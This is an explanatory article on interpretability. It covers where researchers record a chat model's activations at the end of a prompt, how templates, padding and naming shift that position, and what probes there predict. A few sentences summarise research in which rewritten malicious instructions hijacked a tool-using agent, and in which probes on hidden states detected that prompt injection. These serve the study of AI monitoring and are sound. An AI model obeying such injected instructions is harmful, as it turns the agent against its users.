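# Reading a language model's activations at the end of a user's message

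## The end of a chat turn as the model receives it

A chat model is a language model trained further on conversations so that it answers a message instead of continuing it. It first processes the whole conversation so far, then writes its reply one short piece of text at a time. Between these two steps, the model has computed an internal state for the whole message but has not yet produced a word. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such models, can copy and analyse that state, and many of their studies take measurements at this point. They have looked for signs that a model will refuse a request, for its preference between two tasks, and for traces of hostile instructions hidden in an email it has just processed.

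Researchers read activations at the end of the prompt because the computation there can draw on everything before it and produces the first word of the reply. But "the end of the message" can mean several positions. Software wraps every message in formatting that the user never sees, and studies record activations at different parts of that formatting.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

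A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens before the model processes it. Tokens are short strings from a fixed vocabulary, often a whole word with the space before it, but sometimes part of a word, a punctuation mark or a line break. The vocabulary also includes special tokens that users don't type, such as a marker for the end of a message. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers.

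Each layer adds something to the vector. The running total at one token is the residual stream, and "state" or "activation" here means that total after a given layer. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write the update as

h(t, l) = h(t, l−1) + Attn(t, l) + MLP(t, l)

where h(t, l) is the state at token t after layer l. The MLP term comes from a small network that works on one token's vector by itself. The attention term is the only route by which information moves between tokens. Attention compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each available token, and adds up those tokens' value vectors, weighted by how well query and key match.

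In these models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In the message "Name a fruit.", the state at "Name" therefore contains no information about the word "fruit". The full stop can attend to all four tokens, but its state doesn't necessarily contain information about each of them.

During the prompt pass, which many papers call "prefill", the model runs all the prompt's tokens through its layers together. The top-layer state at the last token gives a probability for every possible next token, and the software uses these probabilities to pick the first response token. The model then generates the rest of the response one token at a time. It keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in the key-value cache, so it doesn't have to recompute those tokens. Because later tokens cannot alter earlier states, a researcher can also run a finished conversation through the model and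 recover the state at every position. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), which uses reasoning models' states to predict whether the models will call a tool, collects its data this way.

### One message in three templates

A chat model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens. The chat template is the fixed pattern of special tokens that marks who is speaking and where each message ends. Developers train the model on text in this pattern, and *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which makes a widely used library for running open models, warns that the wrong markers make a model perform drastically worse. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the software gets a reply by appending only the opening of an assistant turn, which the model then continues.

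The table below shows "Name a fruit." in the chat templates of three families of open models. The templates come from Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions*, Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) for Qwen 3, and Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* for Llama 3. Each word and the full stop count as one token each, and descriptions replace the special tokens.

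| No. | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start-of-text marker | turn-opening marker | start-of-text marker |
| 2 | turn-opening marker | "user" | header-opening marker |
| 3 | "user" | line break | "user" |
| 4 | line break | "Name" | header-closing marker |
| 5 | "Name" | "a" | double line break |
| 6 | "a" | "fruit" | "Name" |
| 7 | "fruit" | full stop (last content token) | "a" |
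| 8 | full stop (last content token) | turn-closing marker (end-of-turn token) | "fruit" |
| 9 | turn-closing marker (end-of-turn token) | line break | full stop (last content token) |
| 10 | line break | turn-opening marker | turn-closing marker (end-of-turn token) |
| 11 | turn-opening marker | "assistant" (role marker) | header-opening marker |
| 12 | "model" (role marker) | line break (final prompt token) | "assistant" (role marker) |
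| 13 | line break (final prompt token) | | header-closing marker |
| 14 | | | double line break (final prompt token) |

The turn boundary runs from the end-of-turn token through the final prompt token. It is five tokens long in all three model families. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that Gemma's and Qwen's boundary tokens match one for one. Llama 3 differs because it has no line break after its end-of-turn token and puts another marker after the role. In all three families, the model produces the first word of the reply at a white-space token. Gemma's boundary contains the same line break twice, at Nos. 10 and 13, with a different state at each, so code that searches for "the line break" can easily stop at the wrong one.

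Older formats offer fewer positions to choose from. Llama 2 ends the user's instruction with a single marker and has no separate role marker before the reply. Templates also change between versions of the same model family. Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* describes new markers for the start and end of a turn, so a script that searches for Gemma 3's end-of-turn token will not find it in a Gemma 4 prompt.

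### What papers call these positions

Researchers have no agreed names for these positions. Zhao and colleagues compare t_inst, the last token of the instruction, with t_post-inst, the last token of the whole sequence. Gilg and colleagues name three tokens on the boundary and add an average over the task's tokens for comparison. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026), which probes for the kind of external tool a query calls for, uses the final prompt token and writes it t_T. The term "post-assistant" comes from *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), where the exact token varies with the template.

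Some templates name the speakers in plain text and end with "Assistant:". A 2026 Anthropic study of emotion by Sofroniew and colleagues calls that final colon the "Assistant colon". *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of personas in Gemma, cites the Anthropic result for the position just before the first generated token, and records activations at all five boundary tokens.

"Final token" is the phrase most likely to mislead. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) uses it for the newest token at each step of generation, over as many as 96 steps, so nearly all the states in its dataset come from inside the reply.

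| Name | Where it appears | Which token it means |
|---|---|---|
| t_inst | Zhao and colleagues | last content token |
| t_post-inst | Zhao and colleagues | final prompt token |
| end-of-turn, EOT | Gilg and colleagues | end-of-turn token |
| role-marker | Gilg and colleagues | role marker |
| final-prompt | Gilg and colleagues | final prompt token |
| final prompt token, t_T | Choo and colleagues | final prompt token |
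| post-assistant | Dong and colleagues | a boundary token by the assistant role marker; the template decides which |
| pre_gen | *Therefore I am. I Think* | final prompt token, just before the first reasoning token |
| Assistant colon | Sofroniew and colleagues | final prompt token in a plain-text template |
| Boundary group | *Many Are My Names* | all five tokens of Gemma's turn boundary |
| last prompt token, final input token | general usage | final prompt token if the full template is in place, otherwise whatever the text ends on |
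| final token at step t | *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* | newest token during generation |

Even a defined name for a position can be off by one token. The template that Zhao and colleagues print for Qwen 2 ends at the word "assistant", with no line break after it, so t_post-inst may be the role marker on that model. On its page for Gemma 3, Google states that the prompt ends in a line break but gives an example string without one.

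### How studies record the wrong token

Extraction code often takes the state at the last index of the sequence, regardless of which token is there. This gives the state at the intended token only if the sequence ends where the researcher thinks it does.

The most common mistake is probably leaving off the generation prompt, the empty opening for the assistant's turn. Hugging Face's library controls it with the argument add_generation_prompt. Without the generation prompt, the example ends at the line break after the end-of-turn token in Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 (Nos. 10 and 9) and at the end-of-turn token itself in Llama 3 (No. 10). Hugging Face's guide recommends turning the argument off when preparing training data, so a script borrowed from a training run will have it off. The guide also lists Llama as a family where the argument has no effect, which is true of Llama 2 but not Llama 3. In *Chat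 template ignores add_generation_prompt*, the user caleb-artifact reported that an early Llama 3 template added the assistant's opening whatever the setting, and supplied a fix. With the argument off, the same code would therefore have recorded the final prompt token before the fix and the end-of-turn token after it.

Padding causes a different error. To process several prompts at once, the software fills the shorter ones up to a common length with dummy tokens. If the filler goes on the right, the last index of a short prompt holds a dummy. Hugging Face's *Text generation* gives an example in which a model was asked to continue "1, 2, 3". With filler on the right it produced a long string of 3s, and with filler on the left it continued with 4, 5, 6. According to the notes to *Fix false positive right-padding warning for decoder-only models in pipeline*, a code change in the Transformers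 library, the tokenizer pads on the right by default and the text-generation pipeline overrides this. A researcher who calls the model directly has to handle the padding side themselves. The error is easy to fix because filler on the right comes later in the sequence and cannot affect the states before it, so the correct state is still available at the prompt's last real token.

A default system message changes the context that can affect the final prompt token's state, but not the token's position relative to the end. Qwen 2.5 has a default message that gives the model's name and maker. Qwen 3 no longer includes it, so the two models may receive different inputs for "the same prompt". The example system message in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* for Llama 3.1 includes a knowledge cutoff and the current date. A script that fills in the real date will produce a slightly different prompt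 each day. Gemma 3 has no system role, and Google advises putting such instructions inside the first user message, where they count as the user's own text.

Reasoning models write out their reasoning between an opening and a closing tag before they answer. When a user of Qwen 3 switches thinking off through the enable_thinking argument, the template appends an empty reasoning block after the role marker. The block adds four tokens (opening tag, double line break, closing tag, double line break), which moves the final prompt token from No. 12 to No. 16. Choo and colleagues disable thinking on Qwen 3, so their t_T on that model should be the later position. Qwen's *Quickstart* also describes thinking-only versions of the model, whose template opens the reasoning block so that the prompt ends inside it, and a "no think" command that users can type into the message. That command may well supply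 the last content token.

A smaller error, which the Hugging Face guide also mentions, is to format the text with the template and then tokenize it with special tokens switched on. This can add a second start-of-text marker at the front and shift every position counted from the left by one. You can catch most of these mistakes by turning the recorded token back into text for one prompt per model, but this won't reveal an inserted system message.

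### Probes, steering and patching

A linear probe is a formula that predicts some property of the prompt, or of the coming reply, from a state:

ŷ = w · h + b

Here h is the state at one token and one layer, w is a list of weights as long as h, b is a constant and ŷ is the prediction. Training sets w and b to fit examples with known answers, and the test uses examples left out of training. For a numerical property, this is a regression. For a yes-or-no property, the probe uses a function to convert ŷ to a number between 0 and 1, which is treated as a probability. A linear probe can detect only information that a weighted sum can extract, so a failed probe does not show that the information is missing.

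Researchers usually train one probe per layer and then pick a layer. Choo and colleagues pick it using separate validation data. Dong and colleagues report, for each model, the layer that scored best on the test data itself. They disclose this, but choosing the layer this way somewhat inflates the reported score.

Steering adds a chosen vector v to the residual stream while the model runs, replacing h with h + c · v, where c sets the strength. The researcher then checks whether the output changes. The vector is often a probe's vector w, or the difference between the average states for two groups of prompts.

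Activation patching copies a whole state from one run into another. Gilg and colleagues offer a model two tasks in one order, save its state at the end-of-turn token, and paste that state into a run with the order reversed. If the choice changes to match the first run, the pasted state contained something that determines the choice, though the swap alone doesn't show which part of the vector was responsible.

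Three measures recur in what follows. AUC, or AUROC, applies to yes-or-no probes. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Pearson's r applies to numerical predictions and runs from −1 to 1:

r = cov(x, y) / (sd(x) · sd(y))

that is, the covariance of predictions and true values divided by the product of their standard deviations. It rewards predictions that rise and fall in a straight line with the truth, even if they are all too high by the same amount.

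Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles. The residual stream of Gemma-3-27B has 5,376 dimensions. In a space that size, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.014 of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 between two probe directions is much larger than chance would typically produce. Zhao and colleagues compute a score by taking a state's cosine with the average state of refused harmful requests and subtracting its cosine with the average state of accepted harmless ones. A positive score means the prompt is nearer the refused group.

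### Decodable and used

A property is decodable at a position if a probe can recover it from the state there. The model uses the property there if changing it changes the output. A good probe shows only that the property is decodable, and changing that property may have little or no effect on the output.

Dong and colleagues test for it in agents, models that carry out tasks with tools. They had another model repeatedly rewrite malicious instructions and kept the versions that hijacked the agent. On Qwen3-8B, their probe still detected the presence of an attack with an AUC of 0.999, so the state contained this information even though the agent obeyed the attacker.

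Gilg and colleagues provide the cleanest contrast because they ran the same procedure on two models. Their probe predicts a task's utility, a score for how strongly the model favours it, fitted to the model's choices between pairs of tasks. They then steered the model by pushing the activations for one task up along the probe's direction and those for the other down. On Gemma-3-27B, the probe reached r = 0.874 at the layer they steered, and steering changed the probability of choosing the task pushed up by 0.94. On Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe was more accurate (r = 0.946), but steering changed the probability by only 0.06, and much stronger steering did not help. The Qwen test covered only ten pairs of tasks, and Qwen routes each token through a selection of its parts. Adding a single direction is known to work less well in models with this architecture. The result therefore shows that an accurate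 probe does not guarantee that steering will work, but it does not show that Qwen does not use the information.

Even on Gemma, the evidence is mixed. Adding the preference direction affected the model's choices, but removing it had little effect. When Gilg and colleagues removed it from every token's state, the model made the same choice as before on 98 to 99 percent of pairs, compared with 75 to 96 percent when they removed a random direction. They suggest that the choice is spread over many other directions and survives the loss of one. They also acknowledge that removing one dimension out of 5,376 may be too small a change to matter, but removing a random direction is an equally small change, and it did shift choices.

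## Why the last position is read: the argument from architecture

The case for reading activations at the final prompt token comes from how language models compute. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) records models' states before the first response token to see whether a model will refuse a question it can't answer or make something up. The paper uses the final prompt token because it can attend to the whole prompt, its state is close to the output, and no generated text has entered it. The choice is also practical, since the token is the same in every prompt and recording its state takes only one pass through the model.

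### The reasons for the sampling point

Since tokens attend only backwards, only a token after the user's text can draw on the whole message. This is true of every boundary token, so it is a reason to read at the boundary, but not at its last token in particular.

The last token stands out because of what the model does with its state. To get the first response token, the model rescales the top-layer state and multiplies it by a matrix:

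z = W · norm(h(T, L))

Here T is the final prompt token, L is the top layer, and z contains one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The top-layer vector at T therefore contains everything that determines those probabilities, in a form that a linear map can extract. *Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) applies the same matrix at every token of a prompt and gets a prediction at each one from a single pass. The predictions at earlier positions are for tokens that the user or the template has already supplied, so only the prediction at the final prompt token becomes part of the reply.

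A probe that reads the same token in every prompt cannot classify the prompts by that token's identity. Suppose the harmful requests in a dataset end in a full stop and the harmless ones in a question mark. A probe at the last content token could then separate the two groups perfectly by telling the punctuation marks apart. The final token of a Gemma 3 prompt is always a line break, so its identity carries no information about the label.

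Reading the same token after every prompt does not remove the need to control for the prompt's wording, which can still reach the probe through attention. Kazei checks for this by training classifiers using only features of the question, such as its words, length, topic and expected difficulty. On Qwen3-1.7B, a probe of the model's state predicted whether the answer would be correct with 82.4 percent accuracy, but the best of these classifiers reached 80.0 percent. The state added more when the task was to distinguish upcoming refusals from wrong answers (89.4 against 82.0 percent).

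Researchers can get one state per prompt and layer from the prompt pass alone, and that state doesn't depend on how the software later samples the reply. Replies vary in length and wording, so researchers who study response tokens also have to choose which ones to compare. A safety monitor that reads the final prompt token can act before the user sees any of the reply.

Generated text would also make a prediction less interesting, because once a model has written "I'm sorry, but", a probe that detects a refusal may be detecting those words. Kazei objects to later positions because they mix the model's knowledge with the text it has already committed to generating. At the final prompt token of a first turn, any information about the reply must come from the prompt and the model's weights. In later turns, the prompt includes the model's earlier replies, so only the current reply is absent.

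### From access to summary

Kazei also writes that the state "summarizes the whole prompt". That is a stronger claim than saying the token can attend to the whole prompt, and causal masking does not establish it.

Each response token can attend directly to every prompt token. Suppose a user pastes in a lease and asks for a summary followed by the landlord's name. The first word of the summary doesn't depend on the name, and the model can retrieve the name from the lease when it has to write it. Training penalises wrong predictions regardless of where the model gets its information, so it creates no general pressure to pack the whole prompt into one vector.

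A small example shows what a single attention step can lose. The output of an attention head, one of several attention units that work side by side in a layer, is a weighted sum of value vectors:

y = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

An attention head's weights are positive and add up to 1. Leaving aside the template tokens, suppose a message has two tokens, A and B. At the final prompt token, the head gives them a weight of 0.5 each. A later response token has a different query, which puts 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B.

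| Prompt | Value at A | Value at B | Output at the final prompt token | Output at the later response token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.9, 0.1) |
| Second | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.9) |
| Third | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The head's output at the final prompt token is the same for all three prompts, so no probe on that output could tell the prompts apart. The key-value cache still contains both value vectors, and the later token's output differs in every case.

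A real layer has many heads with different weights, so an exact match across all of them is unlikely. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that for practical purposes it never happens. They treat the squared distance between two prompts' last-token states as a function of the model's weights. This function is so smooth that it must be zero either for all weights or only on a set of measure zero. They construct one setting of the weights where the distance isn't zero, so the function isn't zero for all weights. Random starting weights fall outside the measure-zero set with probability one, and gradient descent doesn't move the model into it. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two prompts with the same last-token state.

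So the final state identifies the prompt, but you cannot read the prompt's details directly from it. Nikolaou and colleagues also give an algorithm that recovers the exact text. It works from left to right, trying vocabulary items at each position until one reproduces the recorded state. The algorithm needs the states at every position, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave recovery from the final state alone to future work.

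Two states can also differ by too little to matter. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) compares a sequence with a copy in which the last token is repeated once. It proves that the two last-token states become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows, assuming that the influence of position fades with distance. This is consistent with the other proof, since a gap can shrink towards zero without reaching it. But models usually run at low numerical precision, where rounding can erase a small gap. In one of the paper's tests, Gemini 1.5 received a row of ones ending in a zero and had to name the last element. It began to answer "one" at about 300 elements. Such repetitive input is close to a worst case, and replacing the ones with alternating ones and zeros helped.

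*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that the last token has the most context to compress and is also the only one that produces the next token. It argues that this defect repeats at each step of a reply. Each response token does have to compress its context in the same way, but it also forms its own queries over the cache, so it can retrieve a detail that the final prompt token's state represents poorly.

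Ordinary words lose detail too. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to identify the token at a given position and its neighbours. Llama 2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". The probes' accuracy for the current and preceding tokens fell sharply within the first few layers at the last piece of such words and at the last token of names like "Star Wars", but not at other tokens. They suggest that the model overwrites the pieces with a representation of the whole word. The exact tokens may survive in a form that a linear probe can't extract, and the study covers only content tokens. Still, the result is a reason to expect a state to contain a phrase's meaning more readily than the user's spelling of it.

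### Which layers later tokens can read

A response token can use the final prompt token's state only as it enters each layer, because layer l computes every token's keys and values from h(t, l−1), the output of the layer below. In a model with 32 layers, a response token at layer 20 reads the final prompt token's state after layer 19. No layer follows layer 32, so no later token attends to its output, and the model uses that output only to predict the first response token.

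Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020) described this limit in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* and proposed an architecture without it. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) describes the only route by which a deep layer's result can reach a lower layer. The top-layer state determines the probabilities, the software picks a token, and that token becomes the next position's input. If the final prompt token's state first contains some result after layer 25, later tokens can attend to it only from layer 26 upwards. Their lower layers get only as much of the result as the chosen token conveys, which may be very little if the token is "The". Designs that feed deep states back to lower layers are still proposals, and *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) is a recent example.

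The architecture lets later tokens read earlier tokens' upper layers, except for the top layer's output, but experiments suggest that they often make little use of them. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) replaced the states of all tokens before the current one with random vectors, starting at a chosen layer. When Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B were asked for a country's capital, noise in the top 30 percent of layers left their accuracy unchanged. They also replaced the state at "Italy" in "What is the capital of Italy?" with the state at "France". This changed the answer to "Paris" when done in the lower two-thirds of the model, but the answer remained "Rome" when it was done higher up.

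Because the answers in this test are only a word long, it mostly shows when the last prompt token has finished collecting information from the country's name. It shows less about what response tokens later take from the last prompt token. Longer replies are more informative about that, and their results were less uniform. On news summaries, Yi-6B tolerated noise in its top layers, but Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B scored substantially worse. On single-digit arithmetic, a fourth model, Llemma-7B, tolerated noise only in the top 10 percent of its layers.

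*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured how much skipping a single layer of Llama 3.1 70B changed the output probabilities for the current prediction and for later ones, using grade-school maths problems. Layers in the second half mattered for the token the model was about to produce but had minimal effect on the tokens after it.

Researchers who want to predict something about the reply as a whole should therefore look first at the middle layers. By then, several layers of attention have been able to move information from the message into the final prompt token's state, and response tokens can still attend to the result. Near the top, the state increasingly reflects the choice of first word. Similarly, in activation patching, a state pasted in at the top layer's output can directly change only the first response token.

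A probe that works best at the top layer may succeed by predicting the first word of the reply. On Qwen3-1.7B, Kazei's probe for correct answers did best at layer 18 of 28, but the probe for distinguishing refusals from wrong answers did best at layer 28. The five most confident refusals that Kazei prints all begin with "As of", so a probe could score well on such refusals by predicting the word "As". A probe at the top layer may still find information from lower layers, because the residual stream carries their additions upwards. But accuracy there is weak evidence that the activations carry information about the rest of the reply.

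For most layers, Hugging Face's library returns the residual stream, but for the last layer it returns the state after the final rescaling. Kazei trained the refusal probe on both versions of the last layer. The accuracy was nearly the same (89.4 percent with rescaling and 88.9 without), but the two probe directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.49. A direction found in the library's last-layer output is therefore not the right one to add to the residual stream before the rescaling.

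### Windowed and recurrent layers

Everything so far assumes that each layer lets a token attend to all earlier tokens. In many recent models, only some layers do.

Gemma 3 has five windowed layers for every layer with full attention. In most sizes of the model, a windowed layer lets each token attend only to the latest 1,024 tokens. This doesn't affect short messages, but if the prompt is 10,000 tokens long, the final prompt token can't attend to roughly the first 9,000 in the windowed layers. Information from those tokens has to reach it through a full-attention layer or through an intermediate token that has already picked it up. The final prompt token still has access to the whole prompt, but it can attend to all of it directly in only about one layer in six.

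Qwen 3.5 goes further. Three out of four layers replace ordinary attention with a recurrent form called Gated DeltaNet. Such a layer has no list of past keys and values. It has a matrix S of fixed size, which it updates at every token and then reads with the token's query q:

S(t) = α · S(t−1) · (I − β k kᵀ) + β v kᵀ

output(t) = S(t) · q

Here k and v are the current token's key and value, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The number α makes old content fade, and β controls how far the new value replaces whatever S already stored under a similar key. In these layers, a later token cannot access individual earlier tokens directly, only what is left of them in S.

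The recurrent layers therefore have to compress the prompt. But they store the compressed version in S, which is separate from the residual stream. A study that records only h at the final prompt token captures just the part of S that this token's query retrieves. The remaining quarter of the layers use ordinary attention with a full cache, so the model can still look up exact details. Gilg and colleagues' steering worked on Gemma-3-27B and failed on Qwen-3.5-122B. The models differ in both their attention and how they route tokens, which makes it harder to attribute the failure to either difference.

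### Why a state predicts later text

The top-layer state at the last position has to contain the first response token's probabilities. The architecture doesn't require it to contain information about the twentieth token, but states do predict text further ahead.

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested this on GPT-J-6B, a model with 28 layers and no chat training. They took the state at the last word of a text such as "Madison Square Garden is located in", pasted it into an unrelated prompt, and checked whether the model would continue with "New York City". In the most successful version, they first trained the prompt to bring out as much of the continuation as possible. This method worked best at the middle layers, where it predicted the token after the next one with more than 48 percent accuracy. A bigram model, which predicts each token from the one before it, reached 20.1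 percent.

The bigram comparison matters because the method supplied the token in between ("New"), which makes "York" easier to guess. The test also included only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. Accuracy ranged from 26 percent where the model's confidence in its next token was low to 95 percent where it was very high, so names and stock phrases probably account for much of the success.

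*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) sets out two explanations. In the first, called pre-caching, the model computes things at one token that are useless there but help at later tokens. It may learn to do this because training adjusts the computation at each token to reduce the error at that token and, through attention, at all later ones. In the second, called breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and later tokens happen to benefit from the same information.

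The paper separates the two using "myopic" models, which are trained so that errors at later tokens cannot change the computation at earlier ones. A myopic model can leave breadcrumbs but cannot learn to pre-cache, so the difference in error between it and a normally trained model measures how much pre-caching helps.

They first built a task that calls for pre-caching. At some positions the model had to apply a sine function to each of the ten preceding numbers and add up the results, which is hard to do all at once but easy if it has already computed each sine. Normally trained models did compute each sine at its own position, even though the current prediction didn't need it. In one version of the task, the normally trained models had an error of 0.003, compared with 1.03 for myopic models and 1.26 for always answering zero.

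On natural text, by contrast, a small GPT-2 model kept almost all the benefit of context without pre-caching. Its loss was 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training (lower is better), compared with 5.33 for a version that couldn't use earlier tokens at all. In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between normal and myopic training grew with model size. All these texts were only 64 tokens long, and the Pythia runs started from models that had already had normal training, so neither result shows how large the effect is in a current chat model.

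Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add a third source, which they call circuit sharing. A model uses the same weights at every position, so a computation learned because it helps at one token will also run at tokens where it doesn't help. Their tiny models, trained on children's stories, lost more from myopic training than GPT-2 did (3.29 against 2.53), though they still handled simple grammar. The effect of pre-caching evidently depends on the data and the model.

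Rofin and colleagues then removed features (directions in the residual stream that respond to a particular kind of content) from Gemma 2 2B and compared the effects on the next token and on later tokens. They also trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further ahead. These maps relied less on the features that mattered most to later positions. They call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs, and it agrees with the GPT-2 result, but it covers only a few tokens ahead and only what a linear map can extract.

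How far ahead a model computes also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) trained models on artificial tasks and measured how much information their computation over the prompt contained about each later token. For text from a formal grammar, this information fell steadily after the first few tokens. For path-finding, where a wrong first step can rule out reaching the goal, it stayed comparatively high for later steps.

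None of these experiments tested a turn boundary, where the explanations make different predictions. After Gemma 3's end-of-turn token, the template fixes the next four tokens, so predicting them requires no knowledge of the request. If the state at the end-of-turn token predicts what the reply will contain, that information cannot be there to help with the next token, so it must come from pre-caching or circuit sharing. At the final prompt token, the next token is the first word of the reply, so breadcrumbs can also contribute. For example, a state that favours "Sorry" as the first word reveals a good deal about the rest of the reply.

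## What probes recover before the first response token

Researchers have trained probes on activations at the end of the prompt to predict whether the model will answer correctly, what kind of work a request calls for, whether a tool result contains hostile instructions, what the user is like, and how strongly the model favours a task. Most of these probes are accurate, but their accuracy is harder to interpret.

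A probe that predicts success may be using information specific to the model, such as whether the model has learned the relevant fact, or information available from the prompt, such as how hard the question is, or both. The better studies therefore compare the probe with a predictor given only the prompt text.

### A worked example: code the model has not yet written

In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) tried to predict, before a model had written any code, whether that code would work. The model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which has 36 layers and 2,560 numbers in each hidden state. The 444 programming tasks came from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that checks answers automatically by running the code against unit tests.

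For each task, Di Cicco ran the prompt through the model once and saved the state at the final prompt token in layers 29 to 36. The model then wrote its code, and Di Cicco labeled the task by whether this first attempt passed the tests. The model passed on 178 of the 444 tasks.

The probe first rescales each of the 2,560 numbers so that all have the same average and spread. Principal component analysis then replaces them with a smaller set of combinations that keeps 95 percent of the variation, and a logistic regression predicts pass or fail from these. The reduction matters because each training set had only about 355 tasks, and a linear probe with 2,560 free weights can usually fit even random labels for that many examples.

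Di Cicco repeated the procedure 50 times, each time holding out a different random fifth of the tasks for testing and choosing the layer using only the training tasks. The most common choice was layer 30. The mean AUC was 0.881, so the probe ranks a task that the model will pass above one that it will fail about 88 percent of the time.

Some of this could come from the length of the prompt, since harder tasks may need longer descriptions. A logistic regression that received only the number of prompt tokens reached an AUC of 0.657. To find out how much the probe depended on length, Di Cicco removed it from the states. For each dimension j, he fitted a straight line to the training tasks and kept only what the line did not explain:

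r_j = h_j − (a_j + b_j · n)

Here h_j is the state's value in that dimension, n is the number of prompt tokens, and a_j and b_j are the line's intercept and slope. Suppose a dimension has the value 2.0 for a 300-token prompt, where the line predicts 1.7, and 2.9 for a 600-token prompt, where it predicts 2.6. The remainder is 0.3 in both cases, so the probe can no longer use this dimension to tell the two prompts apart.

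| Input to the classifier | Mean AUC on held-out tasks |
|---|---|
| State at the final prompt token | 0.881 |
| The same state with length removed | 0.842 |
| Prompt length alone | 0.657 |

The score of 0.842 shows that length is a minor part of the explanation. Subtracting a straight-line fit leaves any curved effect of length in the state, but three more flexible classifiers also failed to get above 0.657 from length alone, so the remaining effect could not produce 0.842 by itself. If hard tasks have longer descriptions, the subtraction also removes some of the state's information about difficulty.

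Task difficulty is the more serious rival explanation. LiveCodeBench labels its tasks easy, medium or hard, and Di Cicco did not test how well this label alone predicts success. A probe that detects difficulty could score well without any information about this model's abilities. If a probe on this model's states predicted a second model's results equally well, it would mostly be detecting difficulty. Di Cicco studied only one model, so he could not make this comparison.

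The model also had to finish within 1,024 tokens. A task that needs a long program is more likely to fail under that limit, so the probe may partly be predicting how long the solution will be. The reported margin of error is only 0.008, but it comes from splitting the same 444 tasks in 50 ways. It shows that the result doesn't depend on a lucky split, but it doesn't show how well the probe would do on a different benchmark.

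### What each control rules out

Besides removing length, researchers use a text encoder as a control. A text encoder is a separate model that turns a passage into one vector representing its content, usually for search. They give the encoder the same prompts and train the same kind of probe on its vectors.

| Control | What can't explain the score if the probe still does well | What still can |
|---|---|---|
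| Random directions in the same states | A difference between the groups that shows up in almost any direction | Every feature of the prompt that goes with the label |
| Prompt length alone, or length removed from the state | Length | Difficulty, topic and wording |
| A classifier on the prompt's words and simple features | Telltale words, dates and known categories | Meaning that word counts miss |
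| A separate text encoder | Content that the encoder also represents | Content that the encoder represents poorly, such as how obscure a name is |
| Topics or datasets absent from training | Patterns peculiar to the training topics | Patterns common to all topics, such as general difficulty |
| Prompts that differ only in a number | Topic, sentence structure and nearly all the wording | The size of the number |

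When a text baseline matches the probe, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the model has added anything to what is in the text. The state may still contain the information.

### Success on factual questions

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) looked for a signal that predicts whether a model will answer correctly across different kinds of question. They tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and recorded activations at the question's last token. They also call this the final prompt token, but the two are the same only if no template tokens follow the question.

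Their probe is simpler than Di Cicco's. They average the states for questions that the model gets right (μ₁) and for those it gets wrong (μ₀), and take the difference, w = μ₁ − μ₀. A new question's score is its position along that direction, measured from the midpoint m between the two averages:

score(h) = (h − m) · w / ‖w‖

The probe was trained on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and the layer to probe in each model was chosen using 10,000 questions kept out of later tests. Performance levelled off around the middle of the model. Training on 160 questions produced a usable probe, and training on 2,560 worked as well as training on the full set of more than 48,000.

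On TriviaQA, which the probe was trained on, a classifier on vectors from an OpenAI text encoder slightly outperformed it. On the datasets it had not trained on, the probe beat the best baseline's AUC by 0.10 to 0.22 for the birth years of notable people, 0.05 to 0.18 for the countries that cities belong to, and 0.04 to 0.15 for Olympic medals. The baselines included the model's confidence, stated as a percentage.

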